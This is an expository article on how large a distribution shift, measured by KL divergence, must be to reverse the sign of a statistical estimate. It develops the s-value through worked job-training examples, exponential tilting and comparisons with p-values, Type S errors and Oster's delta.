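# How far a distribution must shift to reverse the sign of an estimate

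## Estimates, populations and distribution shift

A statistical estimate describes the population that supplied its data, and the same calculation on another population can give a different number, even one of the opposite sign. For example, a hypothetical job-training programme might raise yearly earnings by an average of $1,000 among participants under 40 and lower them by the same amount among older participants. The average effect would be a gain of $400 in a city where 70% of participants are under 40, and a loss of $400 in a city where 30% are. The first city's estimate would not be a mistake, and a much larger study there would find the gain again, with less uncertainty.

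The average effect is a parameter, meaning any number that one can compute from a distribution. Means, regression slopes and average treatment effects (the mean difference in outcome between receiving a treatment and not receiving it) are all parameters. We write θ(P) for the value of the parameter θ at the distribution P. As the example shows, θ(P) may change when P changes.

### Sampling uncertainty and distributional uncertainty

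If a study in the first city were repeated with new participants from that city, the average would be slightly different. Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values measure this sampling uncertainty, which shrinks as the sample grows. P-values do not measure distributional uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which population the estimate will be applied to next. *The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) stresses this point and introduces the measure defined at the end of this section.

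Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, write the total error as a sum. Let P₀ be the distribution behind the data, P the distribution where someone will use the result, and θ̂ the estimate. Then

θ̂ − θ(P) = (θ̂ − θ(P₀)) + (θ(P₀) − θ(P)).

The first bracket is the sampling error and the second the distributional error. For measurements that follow a normal distribution with variance 1, they also give a 95% interval for the mean that remains valid in every population within a distance d of the original. (The distance is the KL divergence, explained below.) The interval extends on either side of the sample mean by

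1.96/√n + √(2d).

With d = 0.02, the second term is 0.2. The first term is also about 0.2 at n = 100 but falls to 0.02 at n = 10,000. More data from the same population will not reduce the second term.

That interval guards against the worst population within the distance. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, arrive at a similar sum from a milder assumption: many small groups in the population become slightly more or less common at random, with no direction favoured. The difference between the same average in two hospitals' data then has a variance proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ plus a third term that doesn't depend on the sample sizes, n₁ and n₂. If the third term equals 0.001, the averages at two hospitals with unlimited records would still differ by about as much as the average in a sample of 1,000 patients typically differs from that of its population.

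In India in 2021, about 25,000 adults a week answered a COVID-19 survey that reached them through Facebook, and about 2,700 a week answered a telephone survey that used a probability sample. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, compared both with the government's count of adults who had received a first vaccine dose. The Facebook survey's estimates were too high by 37 percentage points on average, and the telephone survey's by 14. Even after weighting, 74% of the Facebook respondents had a college education, against 13% in the census. Yang and colleagues calculate that, in the median week, a simple random sample of two people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey, and a simple random sample of nine as accurate as the telephone survey. Collecting more responses from the same population of Facebook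 users would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

Distribution shift differs from the problem of outliers, which classical robust statistics addresses. With outliers, a few records are contaminated, and the analyst gives them less weight to recover the parameter of the clean population. In the job-training example, every record is clean but the parameter itself differs between the cities, so even an estimator that resists outliers perfectly would still give estimates of a gain in one city and a loss in the other.

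### The size of a shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the data and the one where the result will be used. For predictive models, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define it in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* as a mismatch between training and test distributions. They add that one has to restrict the type and degree of the shift before evaluating a model, since no model can perform well on test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Similarly, almost any finding will be reversed in some population, so the useful questions about an estimate concern shifts of a given size or kind.

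Measures of a shift's size start from the density ratio, P(x)/P₀(x), which is how many times as common each value x is under the new distribution as under the original. In the job-training example, the probability that a person is under 40 is 0.7. Suppose it falls to 0.5. The density ratio is then 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, for people under 40 and 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, for people 40 and over. An analyst can use these ratios as weights. If a study has 700 younger and 300 older participants, counting each younger one 0.71 times and each older one 1.67 times gives the average expected from a study with 500 of each.

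The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new distribution:

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/P₀(x)),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. For the coin this is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) = 0.5 × (−0.3365) + 0.5 × 0.5108 ≈ 0.087,

using natural logarithms. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, because the order matters: a coin that moves from 0.5 to 0.7 gives 0.082. For small shifts it behaves like a squared distance, so halving the move cuts the divergence to about a quarter. The table applies this to the age mix, with the average effect in each age group held fixed.

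| Share of participants under 40 | Average effect on earnings | KL divergence from the first city |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (first city) | +$400 | 0 |
| 60% | +$200 | 0.023 |
| 50% | $0 | 0.087 |
| 30% (second city) | −$400 | 0.339 |

### Marginal and conditional shift

The two cities differ only in how old their participants are. To describe this kind of restriction in general, choose some factors E, such as age, and let Z stand for everything else in the data. Any joint distribution splits into two pieces:

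P(e, z) = P(e) × P(z | e).

The first piece is the marginal distribution of E, and the second is the conditional distribution of the rest given E. In a marginal shift, only P(e) changes, as when the programme moves to a city with older participants but people of each age respond as before. In a conditional shift, only P(z | e) changes. Suppose a third city has the first city's age mix, but a new warehouse there already hires most young people, so the programme adds only $300 to their earnings. The average effect is then 0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 1,000, a loss of $90 that no one could have predicted by comparing ages in the two cities.

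The KL divergence of the joint distribution equals the divergence of the marginals of E plus the average divergence of the conditionals. Under a marginal shift, the second term is zero, so the divergence of 0.087 for the age mix is also the divergence of the whole data distribution, however many other variables the study recorded.

When E consists of covariates (background characteristics such as age, gender or education), a marginal shift is called covariate shift. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler note in *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) that many methods for carrying a result to a new population assume that only the covariate distribution has changed. If so, reweighting the old data to match the new covariates is enough. Conditional shift is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call concept drift.

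The remedy for a distribution shift depends on which kind has occurred. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 61% in Maryland. The drop may come from a marginal shift, in which Maryland has more of the kinds of people the model already classified poorly in West Virginia. Refitting the model on reweighted West Virginia data could then help. Or it may come from a conditional shift, in which people with the same demographics have different chances of having a job in the two states. Repairing the model may then require new data from Maryland or additional covariates.

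Real shifts usually change both the marginal and the conditionals. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in a model's average loss into two steps, and the same method works for any average. The first step changes the marginal and keeps the old conditionals, and the second changes the conditionals under the new marginal. Suppose that in a fourth city half the participants are under 40 and the programme raises their earnings by only $600, while the older half still lose $1,000. The average effect falls from +$400 to −$200. The change in age mix accounts for $400 of the drop and the weaker effect among the young for $200. Taking the steps in the opposite order attributes $320 to the age mix and $280 to the weaker effect, so the exact shares are partly a matter of convention.

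Whether a shift is called conditional or marginal also depends on what E contains. If the programme works only for people who own a car, and fewer young people own one in the next city, an analyst with E = age sees a conditional shift. If E also includes car ownership, the same change is a marginal shift. This is why additional covariates can help in the Maryland case. It is also why claims that "only the covariates" will differ in the next population call for caution, since their truth depends on which covariates E includes.

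### What reweighting cannot reach

A density ratio can only make groups already in the data more or less common. If the first city's programme admitted nobody over 60, no reweighting of its participants will produce a population that includes people over 60. For a density ratio to describe a shift from P₀ to P, P must be absolutely continuous with respect to P₀, which means that everything with probability zero under P₀ also has probability zero under P. Where this condition fails, the density ratio would require division by zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. Gupta and Rothenhäusler restrict their measure to shifts that satisfy the condition.

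A sign that is stable under every reweighting of a study's participants may still reverse in a population that includes other kinds of people. If every participant gained something, every reweighting has a positive average, but a city full of people over 60 could still show a loss if the study included no one that old. Cai and colleagues face the same limit when they compare two states, because they can compare how people with given demographics fare only where both states have such people.

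For some applications the restriction matters little. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) study a single number, a system's cost, and argue that a distribution with a long continuous tail is often a natural model for it. Very bad outcomes then already have some small probability, and a shift only needs to make them more common. The restriction is tighter with a finite data set, because the analyst can reweight only the outcomes that were recorded.

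### Two opposite questions and the s-value

Given a measure of shift size, an analyst can assess how fragile a result is in two ways. The first is to fix the size of the shift and find the worst result within it. In the job-training example, if the age mix may move by a KL divergence of at most 0.023, the lowest possible average effect is about +$200. The second is to fix a bad result and find the smallest shift that produces it. In the same example, the smallest shift that brings the average effect to zero has a KL divergence of 0.087.

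Both calculations use the same relationship between shift and result, but they require different inputs. Namkoong and colleagues favour the second because analysts and engineers can more easily name a tolerable loss of money or accuracy than a plausible KL divergence. They compare it to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, where the finding was credible because only an unrealistic amount of hidden confounding could have explained it away. The second calculation is easier to set up, but it mostly postpones the hard judgement, because a user who gets the answer 0.087 still has to decide whether populations like these tend to differ by that much.

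The s-value of Gupta and Rothenhäusler answers the second question with zero as the bad result, the point at which a finding loses its sign. Among all distributions P at which the parameter is zero, take the one closest to P₀ in KL divergence, and convert that divergence to a scale from 0 to 1:

s(θ, P₀) = sup exp(−KL(P‖P₀)), over all P with θ(P) = 0.

("Sup" is the supremum, in effect the largest value, and exp(−KL) is largest when the divergence is smallest.) An s-value near 1 means that a tiny shift can bring the parameter to zero, so the sign is fragile. An s-value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data can do this. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann define the measure by a change of sign instead of by the value zero. The two definitions are usually equivalent, because a parameter that moves gradually from positive to negative passes through zero. The search covers infinitely many distributions,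 but for a mean it reduces to a search over a single number.

For the job-training programme, the s-value is exp(−0.087), or about 0.92, when only the age mix can shift. This is a directional s-value, written s_E, which permits only marginal shifts in the chosen factors E. If everything else can shift too, there are more distributions to choose from, so the closest one is at least as close as before and the unrestricted s-value is at least 0.92.

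## The smallest shift that reverses the sign of a mean

The job-training example was easy to solve because it had only two age groups. In units of $1,000, its average effect is the mean of a payoff that is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and the only reweighting with mean zero gives each value probability 0.5. With three possible payoffs, there can be infinitely many reweightings with mean zero. Suppose a payoff Z is −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so its mean is 0.3. Every reweighting that gives −1 and +1 the same probability has mean zero, but some are much closer to the original distribution than others.

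| Probabilities of −1, 0 and +1 | KL divergence | exp(−KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.632 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.792 |
| 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.0710 | 0.9314 |
| 0.339, 0.322, 0.339 | 0.0699 | 0.9325 |

The last row is the closest of all. Finding it takes a search over one number, however many payoffs there are.

### The exponential tilt

For any number λ, multiply the original probabilities by exp(λz) and rescale them so that they sum to one:

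Q_λ(z) = exp(λz) P₀(z) / M(λ), where M(λ) = E[exp(λZ)].

The expectation is taken under P₀. This reweighting is an exponential tilt, and its scaling factor M(λ) is the moment generating function of Z. A negative λ makes low payoffs more common and high payoffs rarer.

Now take any distribution P with mean zero. Since log(Q_λ/P₀) equals λz − log M(λ), the divergence of P from P₀ splits into three terms:

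KL(P‖P₀) = KL(P‖Q_λ) + λE_P[Z] − log M(λ).

The middle term vanishes because P has mean zero, and the first term cannot be negative. So KL(P‖P₀) is at least −log M(λ), and therefore exp(−KL(P‖P₀)) is at most M(λ). This holds for every mean-zero P and every λ, so the s-value cannot exceed the minimum of M.

It also reaches that point. The slope of M at λ is E[Z exp(λZ)], which equals M(λ) times the mean of Z under Q_λ. At the bottom of the curve the slope is zero, so the tilted distribution there has mean zero itself. Setting P equal to it turns the inequality into an equality, and

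s = inf over λ of E[exp(λZ)].

("Inf" is the infimum, in effect the smallest value.) Gupta and Rothenhäusler take this formula from a 1976 theorem by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. The curve M is convex, so any local minimum is also its lowest point, and a computer can find it by bisection.

For the coin, M(λ) = 0.7 exp(λ) + 0.3 exp(−λ). The sum is smallest where its two terms are equal, at λ = ½ log(3/7) ≈ −0.424. Each term is then √0.21, so s = 2√0.21 ≈ 0.917, and the KL divergence is −log 0.917 ≈ 0.087. The two terms are also the new weights before rescaling, so the tilted coin is fair. The same calculation for the three payoffs gives s = 0.3 + 2√0.1 ≈ 0.932, as in the last row of the table. If the payoffs were in dollars, the best λ would be a thousand times smaller, but s would be the same.

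One can handle a threshold other than zero by subtracting it from Z first. Namkoong and colleagues work out the case of an exponentially distributed cost. If waiting times at a clinic are exponentially distributed with an average of one hour, the closest distribution with an average of two hours is also exponential. Its KL divergence from the original is 2 − 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307, which corresponds to an s-value of 0.74.

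### Normal payoffs and small shifts

If Z follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then M(λ) = exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2). The minimum is at λ = −μ/σ², and

s = exp(−μ²/2σ²).

The closest distribution with mean zero is the same bell curve shifted by μ, with its width unchanged. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes that the reverse problem, finding the lowest mean within a given KL divergence, also has a closed-form solution for normal data. Within a divergence of r, the lowest possible mean is μ − σ√(2r). Setting this to zero gives r = μ²/(2σ²) again.

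For normal data, the s-value therefore depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio μ/σ. Gupta and Rothenhäusler prove that the formula is approximately right for other distributions too, provided the mean is small compared with the standard deviation. The best λ is then also small, and near that λ, M(λ) is close to 1 + λμ + λ²σ²/2, which is smallest at −μ/σ², as in the normal case. In the coin example, the approximation gets worse as the mean grows.

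| Probability of +1 | μ/σ | Exact s | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 0.600 | 0.411 |

At the other extreme, payoffs are always positive. As λ falls towards minus infinity, exp(λZ) shrinks towards zero for every possible payoff, so M(λ) approaches its infimum of 0 but never reaches it. This matches the fact from the previous section that if everyone gains, the average effect is positive in every reweighted population. If a programme instead harms nobody but leaves 30% of people unaffected, M(λ) falls towards 0.3, and so s = 0.3. The average effect is then zero only in a population made up entirely of the unaffected 30%.

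### The s-value and the p-value

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann present the s-value by analogy with the p-value, since a value near zero is reassuring in both cases. But a result can have a p-value near zero and an s-value near one. Suppose a study of 10,000 people finds a mean of 0.1 standard deviations. The z-score, which is the mean divided by its standard error, is 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³. The s-value is exp(−0.005) = 0.995. Sampling error can't plausibly explain the result, but the mean would be zero in a population shifted down by a tenth of a standard deviation.

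| Sample size | μ/σ | z-score | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.607 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.995 |

The first two studies have the same z-score but very different s-values. In the last two, more data improves the z-score but does not change s.

Namkoong and colleagues point out that the smallest KL divergence is the rate function of large deviations theory, which studies how unlikely an average is to end up far from its expected value. By Cramér's theorem, the probability that n independent draws from P₀ have an average with the wrong sign falls roughly like exp(−n × KL), which is sⁿ. For 100 tosses of the coin, sⁿ is 0.00016, while the exact probability of an average of zero or less is about 0.00002. So sⁿ is a crude estimate for any one n, but its rate of decline is right, with each extra observation multiplying the chance of a wrong sign by about s. A p-value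 behaves like sⁿ, so it can become tiny even when s is 0.995 if n is large enough.

Empirical likelihood, Art Owen's method for building tests and confidence intervals, uses nearly the same reweighting. To test whether a mean is zero, the analyst reweights the sample until its average is zero and measures how far the weights had to move. (Owen's usual version takes the KL divergence in the opposite order, which matters little for small shifts.) If the true mean is zero, 2n times the divergence approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects zero when the divergence exceeds 1.92/n, which corresponds to an estimated s below 0.981 with 100 observations and below 0.9998 with 10,000. Gupta and Rothenhäusler distinguish the two methods by scale, since empirical likelihood deals with shifts that shrink in proportion to 1/n, while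 the s-value may involve large ones.

### Estimating s from a sample

In practice P₀ is unknown, so the analyst replaces the expectation with an average over the n observations:

ŝ = inf over λ of (1/n) Σ exp(λZᵢ).

Gupta and Rothenhäusler show that if the moment generating function is finite and has a unique minimum, this plug-in estimator is consistent, meaning it approaches the true s-value as the sample grows. It is also approximately normal in large samples, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of exp(λZ) at the best λ, divided by √n. For the coin, that standard deviation is exactly 0.4, so a thousand tosses with 700 wins would give an estimate of 0.917 with a 95% interval from about 0.89 to 0.94.

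These guarantees concern large samples, and they can fail in samples that look large if losses are rare. An estimate near zero is reliable only to the extent that the sample covers the bad outcomes. For example, a payoff of +1 with probability 0.999 and −99 with probability 0.001 has a mean of 0.9. To bring the mean to zero, the probability of the loss only has to rise from 0.001 to 0.01, which gives s = 0.986. But a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no loss. In that case every observed payoff is positive and ŝ = 0, its most reassuring value, even though the sign of the mean is very fragile.

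### Heavy tails

Requiring a finite moment generating function rules out distributions in which extreme losses are too common. Suppose an analyst wants to lower the mean by m by making losses of about size t more common. This takes an extra probability of roughly m/t. It adds to the KL divergence roughly that probability times the log of the density ratio, which is about −log P₀(loss near t). If large losses become exponentially rare, this log grows in proportion to t, and the added divergence stays roughly constant as t increases. If the probability of a loss beyond t falls only like a power of t, the log grows like log t, and the added divergence is proportional to (log t)/t, which tends to zero. The analyst can then cancel any positive mean with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The formula gives the same result, since M(λ) is infinite for every negative λ, its lowest value is M(0) =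 1, and s = 1.

*What's in a ball?* (2015) reaches the same conclusion from the reverse problem, which fixes the KL divergence and looks for the worst case. For some heavy-tailed models, that worst case is infinitely bad. When the mean is positive, only the tail of losses matters. A few enormous incomes in earnings data cause no difficulty, because a negative λ gives them less weight.

None of this is apparent from the computation, because the average of exp(λZᵢ) is always finite in a finite sample. The estimate ŝ may therefore be well below 1 at first and then rise slowly as more data arrive. Even when the moment generating function is finite near the best λ, a heavy enough tail slows the convergence of ŝ, and Namkoong and colleagues prove that no other estimator can avoid this.

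### Why KL divergence

Gupta and Rothenhäusler justify using KL divergence by analogy with maximum likelihood, which picks the member of a statistical model closest to the data in KL divergence. The analogy is loose, since maximum likelihood takes the divergence in the opposite order. For the coin, the order hardly matters, as the reversed divergence of 0.082 would give 0.921 instead of 0.917. A stronger, practical reason is that KL divergence reduces the search for the closest distribution to one convex curve.

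The choice among smooth divergences of this kind barely matters for small shifts, because they all agree up to a constant factor, but it does matter for large shifts and heavy tails. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. Bringing a mean to zero requires a chi-squared divergence of at least μ²/σ², so the smallest shift that does this is above zero whenever the variance is finite. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that if the probability of exceeding x falls like x to the power −β, the worst-case probability within a given chi-squared divergence falls like x to the power −β/2. *What's in a ball?* examines polynomial divergences as another option for heavy-tailed models.

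Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, has the opposite problem. If payoffs are normal, moving a thousandth of the probability to losses a thousand times the size of the mean is enough to cancel the mean, and a millionth is enough if the losses are larger still. The smallest shift is therefore zero for every normal distribution, so total variation cannot be used to distinguish a fragile mean from a sturdy one.

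Gupta and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that KL divergence cannot describe a new population with values that never occurred in the old one, and they suggest total variation or the Wasserstein distance for such cases. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale of payoffs. Under this measure, even a payoff that is always positive can reach a mean of zero if every value moves down by μ. But the smallest such shift is μ itself, so the analyst learns nothing beyond the mean.

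### The 0.6 rule

In the 2021 version of their paper, Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. They base this threshold on their experience and add that a threshold should generally depend on how much shift one expects between settings.

For normal data, s exceeds 0.6 whenever the mean is smaller than 1.01 standard deviations, so a mean passes only if at least about 84% of individual payoffs share its sign. The coin passes only if it pays +1 at least nine times out of ten. A programme that raised earnings by $1,000 for 89% of people and lowered them by $1,000 for the rest would count as unstable, although its average gain is $780. Very few averages in medicine or social science would pass, so the rule does little to separate fragile findings from sturdy ones when shifts are unrestricted. The authors expected people to use s-values mainly to rank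 parameters, which does not require a threshold. Their 2023 version drops the rule. It describes directional s-values above 0.85 as "unstable" and refers readers to thresholds that other researchers derived from real surveys.

Even ranking findings by s requires care, because σ includes measurement error. Suppose a true improvement in health has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that s = 0.61. If a noisy questionnaire adds independent error with the same standard deviation, the variance doubles and s rises to 0.78. The finding looks more fragile even though the patients' true improvements are unchanged. Directional s-values avoid much of this problem because they average out the noise within groups before applying the tilt.

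## Why the sign is used as the target

The tilting formula works for any threshold, but the s-value uses zero, so it measures how small a distribution shift can bring the estimate to zero, where it loses its sign. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann justify this choice by noting that practitioners often want to know whether a parameter keeps its sign in other populations.

### Decisions and theories

A city can either run the job-training programme or not. If the programme were free, the city should run it wherever the average effect on earnings is positive, whether the gain is $200 or $400. The sign also takes less information to predict. An analyst needs to know the share of participants under 40 to predict the size of the average effect in a new city, but only whether that share is above one half to predict the sign.

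Scientific theories often predict only the direction of an effect. For example, the political scientist Martin Bisgaard proposed that voters accept the same economic facts but assign credit and blame in ways that favour their own party. After good economic news, government supporters should hold the government more responsible for the economy than they would after bad news, and opposition supporters should hold it less responsible. The theory does not imply how large either difference should be.

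To test a theory that predicts only the direction of an effect, researchers need only sign-generalization, which carries that direction over to a new setting. Effect-generalization also carries over the effect's size, but it requires stronger assumptions. To generalize the size to a new population, researchers need data on every characteristic that influences both who took part in the study and how strongly the treatment affected them. For sign-generalization, they can deliberately vary the populations, treatments, outcomes or places in the study and assume that the effect in the new setting lies between the smallest and largest effects they find. If all of those effects are positive, so is the new one. This assumption always holds under a marginal shift, because the new average effect is a weighted average of the effects in the original groups.

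Since estimates are uncertain, researchers can use a partial conjunction test, which Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed to assess whether at least r out of K effects are positive. The analyst sorts the K one-sided p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the r-th by K − r + 1. If a smaller r gives a larger result, the analyst uses that result instead. For example, p-values of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.2 become 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2, which is good evidence for at least two positive effects but not for three.

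Bisgaard ran one survey experiment in the United States and three in Denmark, which together give 12 estimates for each group of voters. At the 5% level, the test supports the predicted direction for at least 8 of the 12 effects among government supporters and at least 11 of the 12 among opposition supporters. This is considerable support for the theory, but it does not establish the sign of the effect in a third country such as Germany. If one of the 12 effects may have the wrong sign, the range may include zero. The s-value is useful in this situation, where some groups gain and others lose, because it measures how far the mix of groups would have to move to reverse the sign.

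### Signs on different scales

Two trials may measure depression with questionnaires that have different maximum scores. This makes the sizes of their average effects hard to compare, but the signs can still be compared because changing the units of an outcome never changes the sign of its average.

However, other changes of scale can reverse the sign. Suppose a programme raises one person's daily earnings from $100 to $110 and lowers another's from $10 to $5. Average earnings rise by $2.50, but average log earnings fall by 0.30, because the second person lost half their earnings. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) shows a milder case in David Card and Alan Krueger's data on fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Employment rose by 2.8 workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 5.4. On a log scale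 the estimate is still positive, but its interval includes zero, running from −0.04 to 0.20. Researchers therefore need to agree on the scale, though not its units, before they compare signs.

### Sign errors in noisy studies

A small study can also get the sign wrong by chance. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error and recommend that researchers estimate how likely one is.

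Suppose the true mean is 0.05 standard deviations and a study has 100 participants. The standard error is 0.1, twice the true mean. Only about 8% of such studies would find a significant result, and about 9% of those results would have the wrong sign. The significant estimates would also be nearly five times too large on average. With 1,600 participants, fewer than 0.01% of significant results would have the wrong sign. The larger sample does not change the s-value, which is 0.999 for normal data.

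*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* criticizes *Beyond Power Calculations*, arguing that the concept of a sign error is a response to the complaint that effects are rarely exactly zero, and that testing against a minimum effect is a more coherent solution. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, calls the two concepts imperfect but "a step forward", and says he would not typically use them directly. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, contrasts Gelman's similar remark that the calculations have mainly rhetorical value with the firmer advice in *Beyond Power Calculations* to do them both before and after collecting data. The case for a minimum effect also applies to the s-value, since zero is rarely the smallest effect that matters.

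### Zero as a default threshold

With zero as the target, an analyst does not have to choose a tolerable loss or a plausible size of shift. But zero can be a poor target for the decision at hand.

An effect can have a stable sign and still be negligible. If a programme raised every participant's yearly earnings by between $1 and $3, its s-value would be 0, which indicates the most stable sign possible. The programme in the first city has an average gain of $400 but a worse s-value, 0.92.

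An effect close to zero has a fragile sign unless it hardly varies between people. This makes the sign a poor target for studies that find no important effect. Suppose a normal outcome has a mean of 0.02 standard deviations, and doctors would only care about an effect of 0.2. The s-value is 0.9998, but raising the mean to 0.2 takes 81 times as much KL divergence as lowering it to zero. The conclusion that the effect is unimportant is therefore much more robust than the sign.

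Costs also change the threshold. If the job-training programme costs $200 per participant, the first city should run it only if the average gain exceeds $200. The gain falls to $200 when the share of participants under 40 drops from 70% to 60%, which gives a value of 0.98 instead of 0.92. It therefore takes a smaller shift to reverse the decision than to reverse the sign of the effect on earnings.

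The usual reply is to subtract the threshold first, as one can for a mean. Gupta and Rothenhäusler extend this to other parameters by defining an s-value for θ − η, where η is any number. An analyst can set η to the cost or to the smallest effect worth having. If costs vary between people, the analyst can subtract each person's own cost before computing the mean. This answers the objections about small effects and costs, but someone must now choose the threshold, which using zero avoids. When users of a study face different costs, a plot of the s-value against η would be more informative than the s-value at zero alone.

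### Reaching zero and reversing the sign

To see why the s-value can usually ask for a parameter of zero in place of a change of sign, take a distribution P₀ at which the parameter is positive and a distribution P₁ at which it is negative, and mix them:

P_t = (1 − t)P₀ + tP₁.

The parameter is positive at t = 0 and negative at t = 1, so if it changes continuously, it must equal zero at some t in between. Because the KL divergence is convex, the divergence of P_t from P₀ is at most t times that of P₁. So for every distribution that reverses the sign, another distribution closer to P₀ makes the parameter zero. For example, an equal mixture of the two cities has an average effect of zero and is closer to the first city than the second city is.

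Once the parameter reaches zero, a tiny further shift usually makes it negative, so the distance to zero and the distance to a negative value are practically the same. An exception is the programme from the previous section that harms nobody and leaves 30% of people unaffected. Reweighting can bring its average effect to zero but not below.

The opposite problem arises if the parameter can jump past zero. Suppose the older participants lost $2,000 each instead of $1,000. The median effect is then +$1,000 where most participants are under 40 and −$2,000 where most are older. No age mix makes it zero, since even an exact half gives −$500 under the usual convention. A search for a median of zero would return an s-value of 0, although the sign reverses as soon as the share of younger participants falls below 50%.

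Means and ordinary regression slopes do not jump in this way. A mixture always keeps some of the original variation in the covariates, so the slope changes smoothly along the path.

### Oster's delta

Jumps have also caused problems in the study of omitted-variable bias. There the distribution of the observed data stays fixed, and the question is how strong an unobserved variable would have to be to overturn a regression result. Economists often measure this strength with Emily Oster's delta. Masten and Poirier (2024) show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that reversing a sign can take a much smaller delta than reaching zero, because the estimate can jump across zero.

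Consider a regression of an outcome on a treatment X, one observed covariate and one omitted covariate. Assume that the covariates are uncorrelated and that each has variance 1. Then

δ = (π₂/π₁) / (γ₂/γ₁),

where π₁ and π₂ measure how strongly the observed and omitted covariates predict the treatment, and γ₁ and γ₂ are their coefficients in the full regression for the outcome. Researchers also have to assume how much of the outcome's variance the full regression would explain, its R². They then report the δ at which the treatment effect would be exactly zero, and usually consider the result robust if this number is larger than 1 in absolute value.

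Masten and Poirier call this number the explain-away breakdown point. They compare it with the sign-change breakdown point, the smallest absolute value of δ at which the effect could be zero or have the opposite sign. They prove that the sign-change point is never above 1, so no estimate's sign is robust by the usual standard.

Near-collinearity makes values of δ near 1 compatible with huge effects of either sign. If the two covariates together predict the treatment almost perfectly, the regression can hardly separate the treatment from the covariates, so the treatment effect β could be enormous as long as the covariates cancel it. This requires γ₁ to be close to −βπ₁ and γ₂ to be close to −βπ₂, so γ₂/γ₁ is close to π₂/π₁ and δ is close to 1. The effect can change sign without passing through zero, because the same δ can be compatible with up to three different effects, the solutions of a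 cubic equation.

Masten and Poirier illustrate this with a study by Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth. In data from 229 German towns and cities, people joined the Nazi Party at higher rates where there were more clubs and associations per inhabitant. The table gives the breakdown points for three versions of the treatment, assuming an R² of 1. In the last column, the omitted-variable bias can be at most twice the original estimate.

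| Associations counted | Explain-away point (absolute value) | Sign-change point | Sign-change point with limited bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.0 | 0.586 | 0.676 |
| Civic | 0.98 | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Military | 1.42 | 0.899 | 0.977 |

The original estimate for all associations together is 0.170. This is by far the most robust of the three results when measured by the explain-away point, but the least robust when measured by the sign-change point. At δ = 0.99, the data are compatible with effects of −18.66, −0.087 and 1.74. Even if values as extreme as −18.66 are excluded as absurd, the result is hardly more robust, as the last column shows.

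In other studies, limiting the size of the bias raises the sign-change point a great deal. In her study of religiosity and development in nineteenth-century France, Mara Squicciarini reported that selection on unobservables would have to be at least 4.1 times as strong as selection on observables to explain away her results. The sign-change point is 1.07 if the bias can be up to ten times the estimate and 2.4 if it can be up to twice the estimate. In a matched sample from Christian Dippel and Stephan Heblich, the explain-away point is 1.71 and the sign-change point is 1 without a limit on the bias, but both are 1.71 if the bias is limited to ten times the estimate. Masten and Poirier accept both studies' results as robust.

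They also ran two meta-analyses covering 58 applications. Among regressions that pass the usual test, the median explain-away point was 2.46 in the first and 9.0 in the second, under Oster's rule of thumb for R². The median sign-change points were 1.21 and 2.21, even with the bias limited to ten times the estimate. In more than half of the regressions, the two points are the same only if the researcher assumes that the bias is no larger than the estimate, which amounts to assuming the sign in advance.

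Part of the problem is δ itself, because under its formula an omitted variable ten times as strongly related to both treatment and outcome as the observed one still has δ = 1. Masten and Poirier credit this point to Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett. The s-value of a mean or a regression slope does not have these problems, but anyone who extends the measure to other parameters should check whether those parameters can jump.

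### Counting analytic decisions

Analysis choices are discrete, so changing one can easily move an estimate past zero. Dang and colleagues keep the data fixed and count how many decisions an analyst must change before a claim loses support. They separately count the changes needed to reach a confidence interval that contains zero and those needed to reach an interval entirely on the other side of zero. In their toy example, the only decisions are which covariates to include and which estimator to use.

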